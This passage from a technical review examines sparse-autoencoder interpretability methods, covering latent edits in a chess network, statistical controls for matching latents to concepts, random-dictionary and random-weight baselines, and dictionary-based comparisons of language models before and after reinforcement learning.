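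Two other edits show that changing a single latent can have a large effect. The latent for squares the enemy rook covers was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 made the pawn look defended and lowered the probability of the mate to 9.32%, a drop of 1.37 in log odds. Adding a false signal avoids the problem of redundancy because other latents can replace a missing signal more easily than they can cancel a new one.

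The most dramatic edit concerned White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate. Removing the layer-0 latent for an own pawn from that square had nearly the same effect as taking the pawn off the board:

| Move | Original | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

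In the first layer, one latent thus holds almost everything the network uses about this pawn. It is much less clear how the later layers use that information. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn makes the queen on h3 seem protected, which leads the network to play too cautiously. Removing the pawn latent weakened a later latent for queen exchanges by 37%, which they take as a sign that the queen now looks unprotected and should move.

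But this path can explain only a small part of the change. Removing the pawn latent raised the mate's probability by about 62 percentage points. Steering the exchange latent at double strength, a far larger edit than a 37% reduction, raised it by only 3.62 points. That steering also made Qxd7 slightly more likely, while removing the pawn latent reduced the move's probability to almost zero. Most of the pawn latent's effect must therefore pass through latents that the explanation leaves out.

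### What double-strength steering does

Lin and colleagues also steered the three bishop latents by adding a multiple of each latent's own contribution to the activation, where the multiple is the steering factor $\alpha$. Steering at double strength lowered the probability of the mate from 28.75% to 0.7%, a drop of 4.05 in log odds, which is about 14 times the effect of masking the link.

Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the contribution, while $\alpha = -2$ replaces it with an equally large one in the opposite direction. This reversed contribution may signal something stronger to later layers than "no bishop protects h7", and such a vector may never occur in ordinary play.

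Lin and colleagues defend the doubling as a substitute for editing a whole group of similar latents. Suppose the three latents contribute 3 units along a shared direction, and other parts of the network contribute another 3. Removing the three latents leaves 3 units, and doubling the edit leaves 0, which is a normal value for a square that no bishop protects. If the other parts contribute nothing, the doubled edit leaves −3, which may be far outside the normal range. An experimenter could check this by measuring activations along this direction on many ordinary boards and seeing whether the edited activation falls within their range.

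They also report that effects on the output are close to linear. For random latents in 100 positions, the absolute correlation between the steering factor and the change in probability averaged 0.96, over factors from −2 to 2. This is weak support for the doubled edit, because each test changed only one latent and most latents have small effects. A correlation of 0.96 also allows considerable curvature. For instance, $x$ and $x^2$ have a correlation of 0.97 between 0 and 2.

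Linearity gives a testable prediction for ordinary removal of the three latents ($\alpha = -1$). The probability would be about 5% if the log odds changed in proportion to the factor, or about 15% if the probability itself did. A result near 28% would mean that most of the collapse came from reversing the signal.

### Latents for competing moves

Lin and colleagues also measured whether BT4 uses the same latents for different moves. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they took the 100 latents whose removal most affected that move, counting the same latent on different squares separately. Path overlap is the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The right-hand column shows the approximate number of shared latents that corresponds to the average overlap.

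| Positions | Path overlap | Shared latents out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Top move clearly ahead | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two moves close | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random sets of latents | 0.17% | 0.3 |

The overlap is about 40 times what random sets would give, but most of the latents belong to only one move. Effects are also much stronger within a set than between sets. When the top move was clearly ahead, removing one latent changed later latents for the same move by 67.1% on average, and those for the other move by 1.8%.

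Some of this separation follows from the architecture. The last layers have to carry each move's information to its own source and target squares, and latents on different squares count as different even if they are the same dictionary entry. The very low overlap in clear positions is also weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because the second move in those positions has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues prefer moves above 25% because the effects on less likely moves are noisier, and a ranking dominated by noise would push the overlap towards the random level.

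The overlap also can't show how many latents a move depends on, because the cutoff of 100 is fixed in advance. A better estimate would come from removing the top-ranked latents together, in increasingly large sets, and comparing the effect with that of removing random sets of equal strength.

In later layers, the important latents are increasingly concentrated on the move's source and target squares. In 1,000 positions, the share of the total effect that came from latents on these two squares rose with depth and was close to 1 in the last layer. A dictionary fitted to those squares near the output might account for BT4's choice of move, but it would explain little about how the bishop, the rook and the pawn on g2 led to that choice.

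## Matching latents to concepts, and the controls this needs

Lin and colleagues picked single latents in BT4 and wrote a rule for each. A researcher who knows a variable's value in every recorded state can instead search the whole dictionary for latents that track it. In a large dictionary, such a search nearly always finds a match. The match means little unless the same search fails on a dictionary or network that should not contain the variable.

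### Precision, recall and coverage

A concept here is a yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "the agent is choosing bucket 2". A latent fires when its strength is above zero or, in stricter versions, above a set share of its maximum. As with the rules for BT4, precision $P$ is the share of firings that fit, and recall $R$ the share of fitting states where the latent fires. The F1 score combines the two:

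$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, recall and F1 all depend on how common the concept is. A latent that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the concept's frequency, so its F1 is 0.4 for a concept present in a quarter of the states.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, scored whole dictionaries this way. They used two eight-layer transformers trained, without any reward, to predict the next move in chess and Othello transcripts. The chess concepts were the 768 combinations of a piece type and a square. To calculate a dictionary's coverage, they found the highest F1 of any latent for each concept and averaged these scores.

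Coverage uses a single latent for each concept, while their other score, board reconstruction, can use several. For each concept, they selected every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. On 1,000 other games, they predicted the concept whenever any of its latents fired, and computed the F1 of the resulting board.

| What they tested | Chess, coverage | Chess, board | Othello, coverage | Othello, board |
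|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random-weight network scores close to zero on board reconstruction, so the high scores in the second row come from something the trained network learned. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many latents detect a piece only in some positions, perhaps as part of a common arrangement. The probes, which are trained on the labels, show that the activations contain more information about the board than the dictionary isolates.

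### How chance produces matches

Tan and colleagues describe a latent numbered 8720 in their board-game agent, so their dictionary must have more than 8,000 latents for 256-dimensional activations.

Take a dictionary of 8,000 latents and a concept present in a quarter of 10,000 recorded states. Suppose that no latent has anything to do with the concept and that each fires on $n$ states at random. The probability that a given latent reaches a precision of 0.8 is

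$$\sum_{k \ge 0.8n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.25^{k}\, 0.75^{\,n-k}$$

| Firings per latent | Probability of precision 0.8 or more | Expected matches among 8,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6% | 125 |
| 10 | 0.04% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 0.003 |

On the recorded states, at least one of the 125 matched latents in the first row fires in 18% of the concept's states, and their joint precision is about 80%. On new states, the same latents would have a recall of 6% and a precision of 25%, which is no better than chance because the concept is present in 25% of states.

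Requiring twenty firings solves the problem only if the firings are independent. Suppose a latent fires on four consecutive frames in each of five episodes, and the concept is either true or false throughout each stretch. The latent then has five independent firings instead of twenty, and the probability of a match by chance goes back to 1.6%.

Ahmed and colleagues guard against this in their robot policies, which learned mostly by imitation. They require a latent to fire a minimum number of times over several episodes, with no single episode supplying more than a fixed share of the firings. They accept a name for the latent only if it also has a precision of at least 0.9 on episodes not used to choose it.

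Some accidental matches persist on new episodes. Suppose the activations at a decision marker form four tight clusters, one for each bucket the agent is about to choose. Along almost any direction, one cluster has larger projections than the other three, so a latent with a threshold just below those projections fires only for that bucket. If the clusters are arranged symmetrically, 8,000 random directions with thresholds set this way would include about 2,000 perfect detectors for each bucket. These detectors would work on every new board, even though no dictionary had been fitted.

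### The Game of Hidden Rules study

The work of Tan and colleagues is the clearest attempt to match latents to concepts in a transformer that learned a task from reward. The two hidden rules send every shape to a different bucket:

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

During the warm start on scripted moves, the agent learned to copy only the accepted moves, but the rejected ones stayed in its input history. By the end of the warm start, it reproduced the script's exact move 43.6% of the time. The actor-critic episodes that followed had up to 100 moves each.

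Once its weights were fixed, the agent often tried one mapping first and switched after a rejection. In one episode under rule 1, it sent a triangle to bucket 2 and, when that move was rejected, sent a triangle to bucket 3. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is qualitative. They don't report the average number of rejected moves per episode, which would ideally be 0.5.

In the SAE's loss, the extra term for predicting the agent's logits had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the reconstruction error. The eight concepts covered the shape of the chosen object and the chosen bucket. For each concept, all latents above a precision threshold were combined with a logical OR, so the group counts as firing if any member does. Recall, measured on 10,000 held-out activations, is the share of the concept's decisions on which the group fires.

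| Concepts | Mean recall, thresholds 0.30 to 0.98 | Recall at 0.8 | Group precision at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.912 | 0.892 | 0.617 |

Even when every latent in a group has a precision of at least 0.8, the group's precision can be much lower. Suppose ten latents all fire on the same 100 correct decisions, and each also fires on 20 wrong ones that none of the others fire on. Each latent has a precision of 0.83, but the group fires on 100 correct and 200 wrong decisions, so its precision is 0.33.

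The perfect recall for buckets therefore overstates how well the dictionary separates them. If the agent chooses each bucket about a quarter of the time, a group with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.513 fires on almost half of all decisions. The average recall and precision give an F1 of roughly 0.75 for shapes and 0.68 for buckets, so the dictionary separates shapes somewhat better than buckets. Both scores are well above the 0.4 that a group would score if it always fired.

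Tan and colleagues mention neither a minimum number of firings nor a separate sample for choosing the latents. Chance could add some matches, as in the 8,000-latent example, but the recall there was only 0.18, so chance can't explain recalls of 0.785 and 1.000.

### What those scores leave open

A dictionary with no latent for any shape, any bucket or the rule would score just as high. Suppose it has eight latents, one for each pair of shape and bucket in the two mappings. "Circle" is then true exactly when the circle/bucket 0 latent or the circle/bucket 1 latent fires, and "bucket 0" is true exactly when the circle/bucket 0 latent or the square/bucket 0 latent fires. All eight concepts get perfect recall and perfect group precision, so the metric cannot detect this instance of the coloured-shapes problem.

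The latents that Tan and colleagues describe individually look like such pairs. Besides the latent for circles sent to bucket 1, they describe latent 8720, which fires for squares sent to bucket 2. The game consistently accepts these moves, plausibly because the agent tries rule 2 first and sends squares to bucket 2 only after a rejection has revealed rule 1. These descriptions are based on the 64 decisions where each latent fires most strongly, and its weaker firings might look different.

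The eight concepts also leave out the agent's estimate of the rule, which is what makes the game interesting. They describe the move the agent is making, which any working policy must represent somewhere before making it. The rule estimate is harder to find, because shape and bucket together already show which rule the agent is following. A latent for the rule would have to fire for all four shapes, and it should keep its precision on shapes the experimenter left out when choosing it.

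The high bucket recall is partly a result of the extra loss term, because the chosen bucket normally has the largest bucket logit. Refitting the SAE without that term would show how much of the recall depends on it.

The paper's main text reports no substitution test, so it is unknown whether the agent would still play well if the reconstructions replaced its activations. It also reports no control with random directions or random weights. The four-cluster argument suggests that a random dictionary could match the bucket concepts almost as well as the trained one, so a random dictionary is the most urgent control to run.

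### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built such controls for language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained each SAE normally and also in three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder is frozen and keeps its random starting directions throughout training. In the second, the decoder is soft-frozen, so each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions are frozen at random values, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.

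The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the latent most associated with a concept, and guessing gives 0.5. In the editing test, a learned mask selects which latents to copy from one word to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

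| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The latents of the soft-frozen version were also almost as easy to describe as those of the fully trained SAE. Another language model used the descriptions to predict where the latents fire with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

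That explanation fits some of these controls better than others. Probing depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder control still trains the encoder, so its good probing score is weak evidence about random matches. The frozen encoder is the proper control for matching latents to concepts. It keeps about 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, a large share for random directions.

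The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because its directions can move partway toward features. If $w$ is a direction's random start and $f$ is a perpendicular feature direction, then $0.8\,w + 0.6\,f$ satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of a given feature, but partial alignment is enough to be useful. They also tested stricter limits. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, explained variance fell to 69.1%, probing to 0.637 and editing to 0.681, so most of the performance remained.

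Across three sites in two language models, explained variance separated the fully trained SAE from the restricted ones in all 30 comparisons. Probing did so in 21 and editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs per version, so probing and editing may have failed in some cases because there were too few runs.

At one site in Llama 3 8B, the editing score was nearly as high for a collapsed dictionary as for a working one. The collapsed dictionary, which was frozen, explained none of the variance and left the probe at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type.

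Tests on synthetic data show more directly that an SAE can explain most of the variance in activations without finding the directions that generated them. Korznikov and colleagues made activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs as many latents as there were directions. When all directions were equally common, one popular type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while TopK found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three types found 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

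### Transformers with random weights

Experimenters use a random dictionary to test whether the fitted directions matter, and they fit an ordinary SAE to an untrained network to test whether the network's training matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the second test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

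They compared several versions of each model, including one from the start of its training. In others, they randomized every weight matrix, keeping the mean and variance of the trained matrix, and either included the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back or left those unchanged. In another control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

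A language model wrote a description of each of 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in a text fitted it. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control with changing token vectors stayed near chance. Reconstruction error was also often similar for trained and random networks. The gap between the two was wider in small models.

The probable reason is that a random network passes on structure already present in its input. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning, so a latent that fires on that one word is sparse and easy to describe even if the network computes nothing. Heap and colleagues checked this with the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens:

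$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $v$, measured on its strongest examples. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models entropy rose with depth, and in the random ones it stayed low. This measure thus separates the two where the description scores don't, although the control with changing token vectors also had high entropy, so a high value alone is no sign of learned abstraction.

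In board games, by contrast, Karvonen and colleagues' board reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.01 when the network's weights were random, because a list of chess moves does not include the pieces' positions and the network has to work them out. Ahmed and colleagues likewise found that a dictionary fitted to an untrained copy of OpenVLA matched no concept under their rule. Single neurons, raw coordinates, random directions and shuffled labels also matched none on that policy. In the parts of π0.5 and LingBot-VLA that compute the movement, however, raw coordinates matched some motion concepts. That fits the suspicion about the bucket latents, since a concept close to the output is easy to find in almost any set of directions.

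Neither of the two critical papers rejects the method. Heap and colleagues stress that trained networks may well contain meaningful features that the usual scores fail to single out. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They are right that a trained dictionary may still be correct when a random one scores as well, but the score is then no evidence for it. That evidence has to come from tests that random dictionaries fail.

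### Knockoff latents

When a search returns a hundred latents for one concept, a researcher also wants to know how many of them are false. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, borrowed a method from statistics that estimates this. For each latent it creates a knockoff, an artificial variable that correlates with the other latents as the original does but has no connection of its own to the concept. A classifier then learns to predict the concept from originals and knockoffs together. The score of latent $j$ is

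$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ its weight on the knockoff. For an irrelevant latent, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects all latents above the smallest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le q$$

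and $q$ is the expected share of false selections that the researcher accepts.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M and the question of whether a film review is positive or negative, with 4,096 sentences and $q = 0.1$. The method selected 129 of the 512 latents tested. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had equally strong negative scores.

Enkhbayar's inference that about 75% of the tested latents carry no relevant signal is too strong. A latent may miss the threshold because the sample is small, or because the classifier gives the weight to another latent that carries the same information. The 512 tested latents were also the most active of 32,768, so the test excluded nearly all rarely active ones. The guarantee on false selections holds only if the knockoffs imitate the true distribution of the latents, but Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian, and real latents are never negative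 and usually zero.

The calculation also treats the samples as independent, but neighbouring states in a policy's episode are not. Using one state per episode would avoid this, though it would require many more episodes.

### Controls for a policy

Four controls would answer most doubts about a study like Tan and colleagues'. Each control repeats the whole search, including the choice of thresholds, with one component replaced.

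| Control | How to run it on the board-game agent | What an equally high score would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | Give a copy with redrawn weights the trained agent's recorded games, and fit a new SAE to its activations | The concept is readable without any learning |
| Shuffled labels | Exchange the concept labels between episodes | The search finds matches by luck |
| Random dictionary | Freeze the encoder's directions at random values and learn only the thresholds and decoder | Learning the encoder's directions added nothing |
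| Raw observation | Fit the SAE to the encoded board and history instead of the activations | The input already displays the concept |

The untrained copy has to process the trained agent's games. Its own moves would be random, so a difference between the boards could be mistaken for a difference between the networks. Redrawing the weights with the trained matrices' mean and variance gives a better null than using the weights from the start of training, because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. Labels should be shuffled only among moves at the same point in their episodes. Otherwise the shuffle also destroys harmless regularities, such as the board emptying over time. If the concept is constant within an episode, as the hidden rule is, labels have to be swapped between whole episodes.

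If the original SAE was trained with an extra loss term for predicting the logits, the random dictionary should be too. A copy of the agent saved after the warm start, before any reward, would also be a useful control because it separates what the agent learned by imitation from what it learned from reward.

The controls will probably give different results, and the differences would be informative. The match between a latent and the chosen bucket should disappear in the untrained policy, because finding that bucket requires inferring the rule, but the match could easily remain with a random dictionary. Supposed reasoning latents in language models need the same controls, because they may simply respond to particular words.

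Even a latent that beats all four controls may not have the effect its name suggests. Ahmed and colleagues held named latents at a high value while the robot moved. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts in OpenVLA, the arm then moved in the named direction on at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, the name of the latent for movement along +x correctly predicted when it was on, but holding it high reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when they used random latents.

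## Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers who study a language model trained by reinforcement learning usually also have the model from before that training, so they can look for what the training changed. The comparison needs a dictionary that applies to both models, and how they fit it limits which changes they can find.

### The model as a policy

A language model's actions are its next tokens. Each one simply joins the text, so the model's own choices produce every state after the question $q$. The probability of a complete answer $y$ is

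$$\pi(y \mid q) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Most of the trained models below learned with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Every token of answer $i$ then has the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, every token in those two has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the other six has −0.58. GRPO has no critic, so nothing in the training objective requires the network to represent the value of a half-finished answer.

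### What a shared dictionary can miss

If researchers fit a separate SAE to each network, latent 500 in one SAE has no relation to latent 500 in the other. They can try to match latents by direction, but a failed match may come from the SAEs rather than from reinforcement learning. Using one dictionary for both networks avoids this problem and is reasonable when reinforcement learning changes the original network only a little.

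The drawback of a fixed dictionary is that it can describe changes only with the latents it already has. Suppose reinforcement learning adds a variable along a new direction, and the closest latent has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with it. That latent can account for at most 9% ($0.3^2$) of the new variable's squared length, which leaves at least 91% in the residual. Several latents together can account for more, but the researcher then sees small changes in existing latents, under their existing labels, instead of a separate entry for the new variable.

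### Crosscoders

One remedy is to fit the dictionary to both networks at once. A crosscoder is an SAE with a single code for several networks but separate dictionary directions for each. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, built one for three language models: a base model, a copy with supervised fine-tuning and a copy trained with GRPO. All three read the same text, and their activations $x^{(i)}$ at each token jointly determine the code:

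$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i W^{(i)}_{\text{enc}} x^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{(i)} = b^{(i)}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k z_k\, u^{(i)}_k$$

The loss adds up the three reconstruction errors and charges each latent for its strength times the total length of its three directions. These directions can have any length, and a latent that only one network needs should end up with near-zero directions for the others. The attribution score measures this. For the reinforcement-learned model $R$, it is

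$$\frac{\|u^{(R)}_k\|_1}{\sum_i \|u^{(i)}_k\|_1}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A score of one third means that the latent is equally strong in all three models, and a score near 1 means that it belongs to $R$ alone.

Shi and colleagues trained both copies on the same 47,000 maths problems, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and, in a second experiment, from Qwen2.5-7B. The supervised copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, while the other copy received rewards for its final answers. In both experiments, the supervised model had many latents with high attribution scores, and the model trained by reinforcement learning had far fewer. They show this only in histograms, without giving counts.

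The score has two weaknesses. It compares only the lengths of the directions, so a latent whose direction turned by 90 degrees during training still counts as shared if its length stayed the same. The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a feature contributes 2 units to the supervised model's activations and 1 unit to each of the others, the latent's strength is 1, and the penalty weight is 2. In each model, the best length $w$ for a contribution $c$ minimises

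$$(c - w)^2 + 2w$$

which gives $w = c - 1$. The lengths are then 1, 0 and 0, and the latent gets a score of 1 for the supervised model even though all three models contain the feature. Some of the supervised model's exclusive latents may therefore be features that fine-tuning only strengthened.

The design also makes changes in the supervised model easier to find. That model was trained with a learning rate fifty times higher than the one used for reinforcement learning. Half of the crosscoder's 400 million training tokens came from another language model's reasoning traces, the kind of text the supervised model had learned to imitate. None came from the reinforcement-learned policy's own answers, so a variable that matters mainly in those answers might have been too rare for the crosscoder to learn a latent for it. The variable would then be in the residual, but Shi and colleagues do not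 report reconstruction error for any of the three models.

They also conclude that the features specific to reinforcement learning keep changing during training. They trained a separate two-model crosscoder at each of five checkpoints and compared the 50 latents most specific to the trained model. The overlap in these latents between neighbouring checkpoints was high for supervised fine-tuning and negligible for reinforcement learning until near the end of training. But they point out that latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. Even if those latents do correspond, a model with hardly any specific latents has no clear top 50, so small random differences could change which latents are included.

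### Latents that seem to carry generalisation

The models trained by reinforcement learning also improved on questions outside mathematics, and Shi and colleagues looked for latents responsible for this. They selected latents that were more active at the last token in the trained model than in the base model, using questions that only the trained model answered correctly. Fifty latents met this criterion on all five question sets for the smaller model, and 16 did for the larger one.

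Switching these latents off in the trained models lowered accuracy on the selected questions by 14 to 46 percentage points. Setting them to a high value in the base models raised it by 12.5 to 56 points. However, because of how the questions were selected, the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%, so any disruptive edit can only lower the first score and raise the second. On two question sets that played no part in choosing the latents, the base models gained 23 to 24 points on LogiQA and 28 to 33 points on PIQA. Random guessing would gain 25 points on LogiQA, which has four options per question, and 50 on PIQA, which has two. Some other gains are well above chance, such as 56 points on the four-option set SciQ, but the experiment lacks a control that edits random latents with equal strength.

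### One dictionary for every checkpoint

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method called Fixed-SAE Track. It fits one TopK SAE to activations pooled from the starting model and all later checkpoints, then freezes the SAE. Because of the pooling, a direction that appears only late in training can still get a latent. Each latent's drift is the change in its average strength between the first and the last checkpoint.

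Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, and 13 checkpoints from 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems. The SAE had 12,288 latents, 32 of them active, and covered the last layer at the final token of the prompt. About ten latents accounted for most of the drift. The ones that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around formulas. The ones that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps.

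The SAE already left 52.1% of the variance unexplained before reinforcement learning, and it left 53.9% unexplained afterward. Du and colleagues take the small rise as a sign that the dictionary still worked. If the trained model had a new variable that the dictionary missed completely, and the rest of the activation fitted as well as before, that variable would have to hold 3.8% of the trained model's variance to produce this rise. But a variable that matters on one prompt in a thousand would normally hold much less, so the dictionary could miss it entirely without a visible effect on the total unexplained variance. Du and colleagues did not divide the unexplained variance into linear and nonlinear parts or check whether its directions changed.

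Pooling also makes new variables rarer in the SAE's training data. If every checkpoint contributes equally, a variable that is present only in the final model, on 1% of its prompts, appears in fewer than 0.1% of the pooled activations. An SAE with limited capacity may well use its latents for more common variables instead.

The measure of turnover also misses any variable for which the dictionary has no latent. Du and colleagues compared the sets of latents active before and after training by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The result was 0.716, which they describe as 28% turnover. If the two sets are the same size, they share 83% of their members.

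Du and colleagues announce a synthetic benchmark to test Fixed-SAE Track directly, using new features that are known by construction, but they report no results from it. It is therefore unknown how common or strong a new feature must be before the method detects it.

### Steering the earlier model

Du and colleagues also added the directions of the strengthened latents to the starting model's activations to test whether it would then behave like the trained model. The reward required a correct answer inside a special wrapper, so they scored correctness and format separately.

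| Model | Correct and in wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| The same model, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the performance gain, but in the published accuracies the steered model gained 14.2 points and the trained model 12.5, a recovery of 114%. The confidence intervals correspond to about 120 problems, of which the base model solved 6 in the required format, the steered model 23 and the trained model 21. The steered result is also the best from four steering strengths. The data are therefore compatible with full recovery or much less.

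Most of the recovered gain comes from formatting. When correct answers count in any format, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, or about four problems. The steering result therefore supports only the narrow claim that a few fixed directions are enough to make this model put its answers in the wrapper. As with most edits to latents, the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct was left in place, so the test doesn't measure reconstruction quality.

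Training for another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when answers were accepted in any format, so longer training seems to change more than how answers are presented. Du and colleagues identified a small set of latents linked to arithmetic. Switching them off in the trained model lowered accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on one set of maths problems and from 20.8% to 11.7% on another. Switching off random sets of latents of the same size had almost no effect. But holding the arithmetic latents at a chosen level in the earlier model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

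The dictionary may still be adequate despite this failure. The trained model kept the arithmetic latents active while it wrote, whereas in the earlier model their activity faded. A dictionary can describe this difference in timing, but holding the latents at one level throughout the answer doesn't reproduce it. The missing 28 points could also depend on latents outside the chosen set, or on the half of the variance in the residual. Steering token by token with the trained model's own codes would help separate these explanations.

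It is less certain which latents change than what they broadly represent. Du and colleagues fitted several kinds of SAE to the same activations and compared the directions that grew most. Among the sparse kinds, the best matches had a cosine similarity of only about 0.30, against 0.05 for random directions. With every kind, formatting grew stronger and content weaker.

### A frozen dictionary inside the training loop

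*SAEPO* gives the dictionary a practical role. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which rewards useless tokens in right answers and penalises good steps in wrong ones. SAEPO uses the frozen SAE to tell tokens apart. It compares each token's sparse code with the codes of all tokens in the other answers to the same question. A token that resembles tokens in right answers more than tokens in wrong ones gets a positive score $\hat{S}_{i,t}$, and the advantage becomes

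$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \alpha\,\hat{S}_{i,t}$$

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 35.6% with ordinary GRPO and 38.7% with SAEPO. SAEPO's accuracy fell to 36.5% when it used the original activations instead of sparse codes, and to 25.5% when the sign of its score was reversed. So the codes remained informative while the policy changed. But the comparison with the original activations may understate how useful they are. If they all share a large offset, their cosine similarities are all close to 1, and subtracting the mean first could make them much more useful.

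Another experiment tested whether the score reflects correct reasoning. A different language model made minimal edits to single steps in answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, such as changing $8 \times 3 = 24$ to $8 \times 3 = 25$. Introducing an error lowered the score of the edited tokens by 0.58 standard deviations on average, and correcting one raised it by 0.16. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base continued from the edited text, introducing an error cut its success rate from 74% to 17%. But the score might fall because right answers to the same question contain the number 24. A latent for "24" would then be enough to explain the drop, without a latent for correct steps.

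None of this measures how well the dictionary fits the trained policy, because the score uses only the encoder and ignores the reconstruction and its residual. A frozen encoder could keep producing useful codes even as the dictionary explained less of the activation. Training was also fairly limited, with 250 steps for the smallest model and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the fit might be worse after longer runs.

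Researchers could compare the thousand most active latents before and after training, but a high overlap would be evidence only about common latents. At least one SAEPO dictionary has more than 77,000 latents, so the top thousand make up about 1.3% of it. A latent that went from never firing to firing on one token in ten thousand could change how the policy handles a rare kind of mistake and still not enter the top thousand. If the policy represents a new variable along a direction outside the dictionary, even comparing every latent would not reveal it.

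### Reasoning latents that respond to words

Researchers also need to label correctly the latents that become more active after training. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested a common way to find "reasoning" latents. Researchers run a model on texts with and without step-by-step reasoning and select the latents whose activity differs most. But reasoning texts also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so the selected latents may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

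Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the largest difference in each of 22 configurations, which covered several model families, layers and datasets. For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into texts without reasoning, as three single tokens, as short phrases, or together with the words that usually come before them. This activated 45 to 90% of the latents, depending on the configuration.

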